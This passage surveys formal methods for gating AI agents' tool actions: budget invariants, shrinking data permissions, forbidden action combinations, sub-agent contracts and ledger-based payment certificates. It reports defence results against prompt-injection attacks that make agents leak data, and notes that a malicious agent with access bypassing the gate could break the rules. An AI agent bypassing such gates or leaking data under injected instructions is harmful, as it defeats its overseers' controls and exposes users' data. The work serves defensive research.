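A gate cannot make outsiders obey the rely condition. It can, however, choose a condition that they will probably meet and keep enough in reserve for everything the condition allows. Ciliberto and colleagues consider an agent that rents cloud computers. Let b be the bill so far, r the highest rate at which the running jobs can add to it, h the time needed to shut them down, and B the budget. Their invariant includes

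b + r·h ≤ B

With a budget of 100, a rate of 2 per minute and a shutdown time of 5 minutes, the bill must not exceed 90 while the jobs run normally, because the shutdown will use the last 10. If the control step is to wait another 10 minutes before checking again, the bill must be at most 70.

Other outside changes have no useful bound. An airline can cancel a flight at any time, so a contract that depends on the flight needs a permitted way to continue or stop after a cancellation.

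The rely condition covers outsiders, but the agent may also have access that bypasses the gate. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a proof would then have to allow for everything the agent could do through that access. If the agent could use it to break the rule, no action can pass. They instead isolate the agent so it can affect the protected system only through the gate. The designers can then analyse each tool without the agent, and their results apply to every agent, including a malicious one.

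Coverage also requires an accurate model of each tool. The model may include results that never happen, but it must cover every result that can happen, including the states halfway through a call. It must also allow at least one result for the proposed call, or the certificate would be vacuous.

### Authority that can only shrink

Some rules concern what an agent may do with information after several tools have processed it. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, attach a set of permitted destinations to every piece of data. When a tool t combines inputs x₁, …, xₖ into an output y, the output's permissions are

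B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the most that the tool's outputs may ever have. If salary data may appear only on the user's screen and public news may go anywhere, a summary of both may appear only on the screen.

The permissions of an output never exceed those of any input. Because every step preserves this property, it holds for chains of any length. Data can therefore reach a destination only if the permissions of every contributing source allow it, unless someone explicitly grants an exception.

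Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 tasks with attacks and 26 harmless ones. ChainCaps reduced the attacks' success rate from 25–68 percent, depending on the model, to 0–4.8 percent. The agents still completed 96–100 percent of the harmless tasks. But the theorem assumes correct declarations of what each data source permits and what each tool does. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the declarations, but only 27.3 percent of attacks when the declarations were naive.

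Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, instead lists combinations of actions that must not occur in the same session, such as reading a confidential document and sending an external email. The gate compares each request with the session's history. When an agent delegates, the sub-agent's scope combines the agent's own scope with that of the sub-agent's role:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data, and X the list of forbidden combinations. No delegation can add to R, A or D, remove anything from X, or raise a limit such as the maximum number of irreversible actions.

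Muruaga proves that no forbidden combination can occur if the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the gate admits requests one at a time. The list must be complete because the guarantee doesn't cover a harmful combination that nobody has listed. The gate must admit requests one at a time because two requests checked against the same history could together complete a forbidden combination.

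Muruaga tested the gate without relying on the model to resist manipulation, by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the gate reduced data leaks from between 75 and 100 percent to zero in all four domains. Manipulation is harder to describe as a combination of actions, but a further check against the session's declared purpose reduced it from 90.5 to 12.1 percent. With the protection in place, agents completed 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points less of their legitimate work in the two settings tested.

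Both systems block some harmless actions. Muruaga's rule forbids the email even if it has nothing to do with the document. ChainCaps tracks the data but cannot determine which parts of a model's context influenced a reply, so once restricted data enters the context, the restriction applies to everything the model writes afterwards. In a set of difficult harmless cases, clearing the context between tasks reduced wrongful blocks from 45 to 20 percent.

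### The specification to hand to a sub-agent

Shrinking a sub-agent's permissions limits the harm it can do, but does not ensure that its work fits with everyone else's. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) proposes treating the sub-agent's work as the missing part of the system and giving the sub-agent the contract quotient, which is the least demanding contract that still completes the system.

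Their example is a warehouse robot that has to reach a dock while staying 0.40 metres from a worker. A language model writes the program that steers it. The robot's perception reports people's positions accurately only if the robot turns slowly. If the instruction covers only the dock and the worker, the program could turn the robot too fast and receive wrong positions. Tests with idealised versions of the other parts would not reveal the fault, because an idealised part has no assumption to break. The quotient includes the limit on turning because perception's contract assumes it.

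The same applies to payments. Suppose one agent will use the account, which holds 100, to buy a flight. It guarantees to spend at most 60 and assumes that other agents leave 60 for it. A second agent will book a hotel. The instruction "never overdraw the account" would let the hotel agent spend 60 if it paid first, which would leave only 40 and break the flight agent's assumption. The quotient requires the hotel agent to spend at most 40.

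The calculation can include only assumptions that someone has written down. If perception's contract omitted the limit on turning, so would the quotient.

### From the gate's record to the world

A ledger can show a payment as within budget but omit a fee that the bank adds. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore split the theorem's last premise into fidelity and adequacy. Fidelity means that the record remains a true description of the world. Adequacy means that the world is safe if the record is true and satisfies the contract.

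For payments, they obtain fidelity by reserving money before spending it. The gate enters each payment in its ledger with an upper limit and only then instructs the payment provider. For payment j, let rⱼ be the limit in the ledger, uⱼ the limit the provider has accepted and aⱼ the amount charged so far. At every moment,

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ

The first inequality depends on the provider never charging more than the limit, fees included. The gate can ensure the second by its own procedure, if nobody else can use its access to the account. Adding both inequalities over all payments shows that the total charged is at most the total reserved. If the contract keeps the total reserved within the budget, adequacy follows.

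If the ledger recorded each payment when its receipt arrived, it would miss payments that the provider had accepted but not yet confirmed.

Fidelity also depends on what a record means. A record that the hotel issued a confirmation stays true even if the booking is later cancelled and the hotel no longer holds the room. A certificate that relies on the room must therefore contain the hotel's commitment to hold it and the date that commitment expires.

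Errors can also enter the record through accepted data. Besanson's data check relies on values it accepted earlier to make later corrections. Some wrong but plausible prices passed the check, and in one workflow they caused an average of 14.7 wrong substitutions per run. Requiring three consistent observations before relying on a value reduced the average to 0.2.

A proof of adequacy covers only the written safety rule, which may not express what people want. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. They suggest having AI systems draft contracts and check them for such unwanted outcomes before anyone signs. They have not yet measured how well this works, or how often agents would find the required proofs in time.

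### Two agents and one account

The original certificates for the two payments of 60 referred to the opening balance of 100. Certificates that add up can refer to a ledger instead. Let r be the total of all the payment limits in the gate's ledger, starting at 0, and let the invariant be r ≤ 100. Either agent can use this certificate for a payment of up to q:

| Part of the certificate | Content |
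|---|---|
| Precondition | r + q ≤ 100 |
| Action | add q to r, then instruct the bank to pay at most q |
| Postcondition | the payment is in the ledger, and r ≤ 100 |
| Timing | the gate tests the precondition and adds q in one indivisible step |
| Limits on others | nobody else withdraws from the account or reduces an entry in the ledger |
| Access | only the gate can instruct the bank |
| Link to the world | the bank charges at most q for this payment, fees included |

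The proof is that, while the action runs, the ledger's total is either r or r + q, and the precondition ensures that both are at most 100.

Suppose both agents prepare a payment of 60 while r is 0:

| Proposal | Gate's test | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A pays up to 60 | 0 + 60 ≤ 100, true | 60 |
| Agent B pays up to 60 | 60 + 60 ≤ 100, false | 60 |
| Agent B pays up to 40 | 60 + 40 ≤ 100, true | 100 |

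All five premises hold. The handover holds because, after every payment, the ledger contains the exact total that the next precondition needs. The indivisible step keeps the precondition fresh and makes the payments serializable. The limits on others and the gate's sole access to the bank satisfy the third and fourth premises. The fifth holds because the total charged is at most r, which is at most 100, so the account is never overdrawn. The argument is the same for any number of agents and payments.

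Agent B's first certificate was correct when B prepared it, but the gate still had to refuse it. If proofs are slow to prepare, the agents can divide the account instead, with a limit of 60 for A and 40 for B. B's precondition then becomes r_B + q ≤ 40, where r_B is the total of B's payments. A cannot make this false, so B's certificate stays valid until B makes another payment.

The ledger can also block payments the account could cover. If A's flight costs 55, the ledger still counts 60, so B cannot use the other 5. To release that money safely, the gate would need the bank to confirm that no further charge for the flight can arrive.
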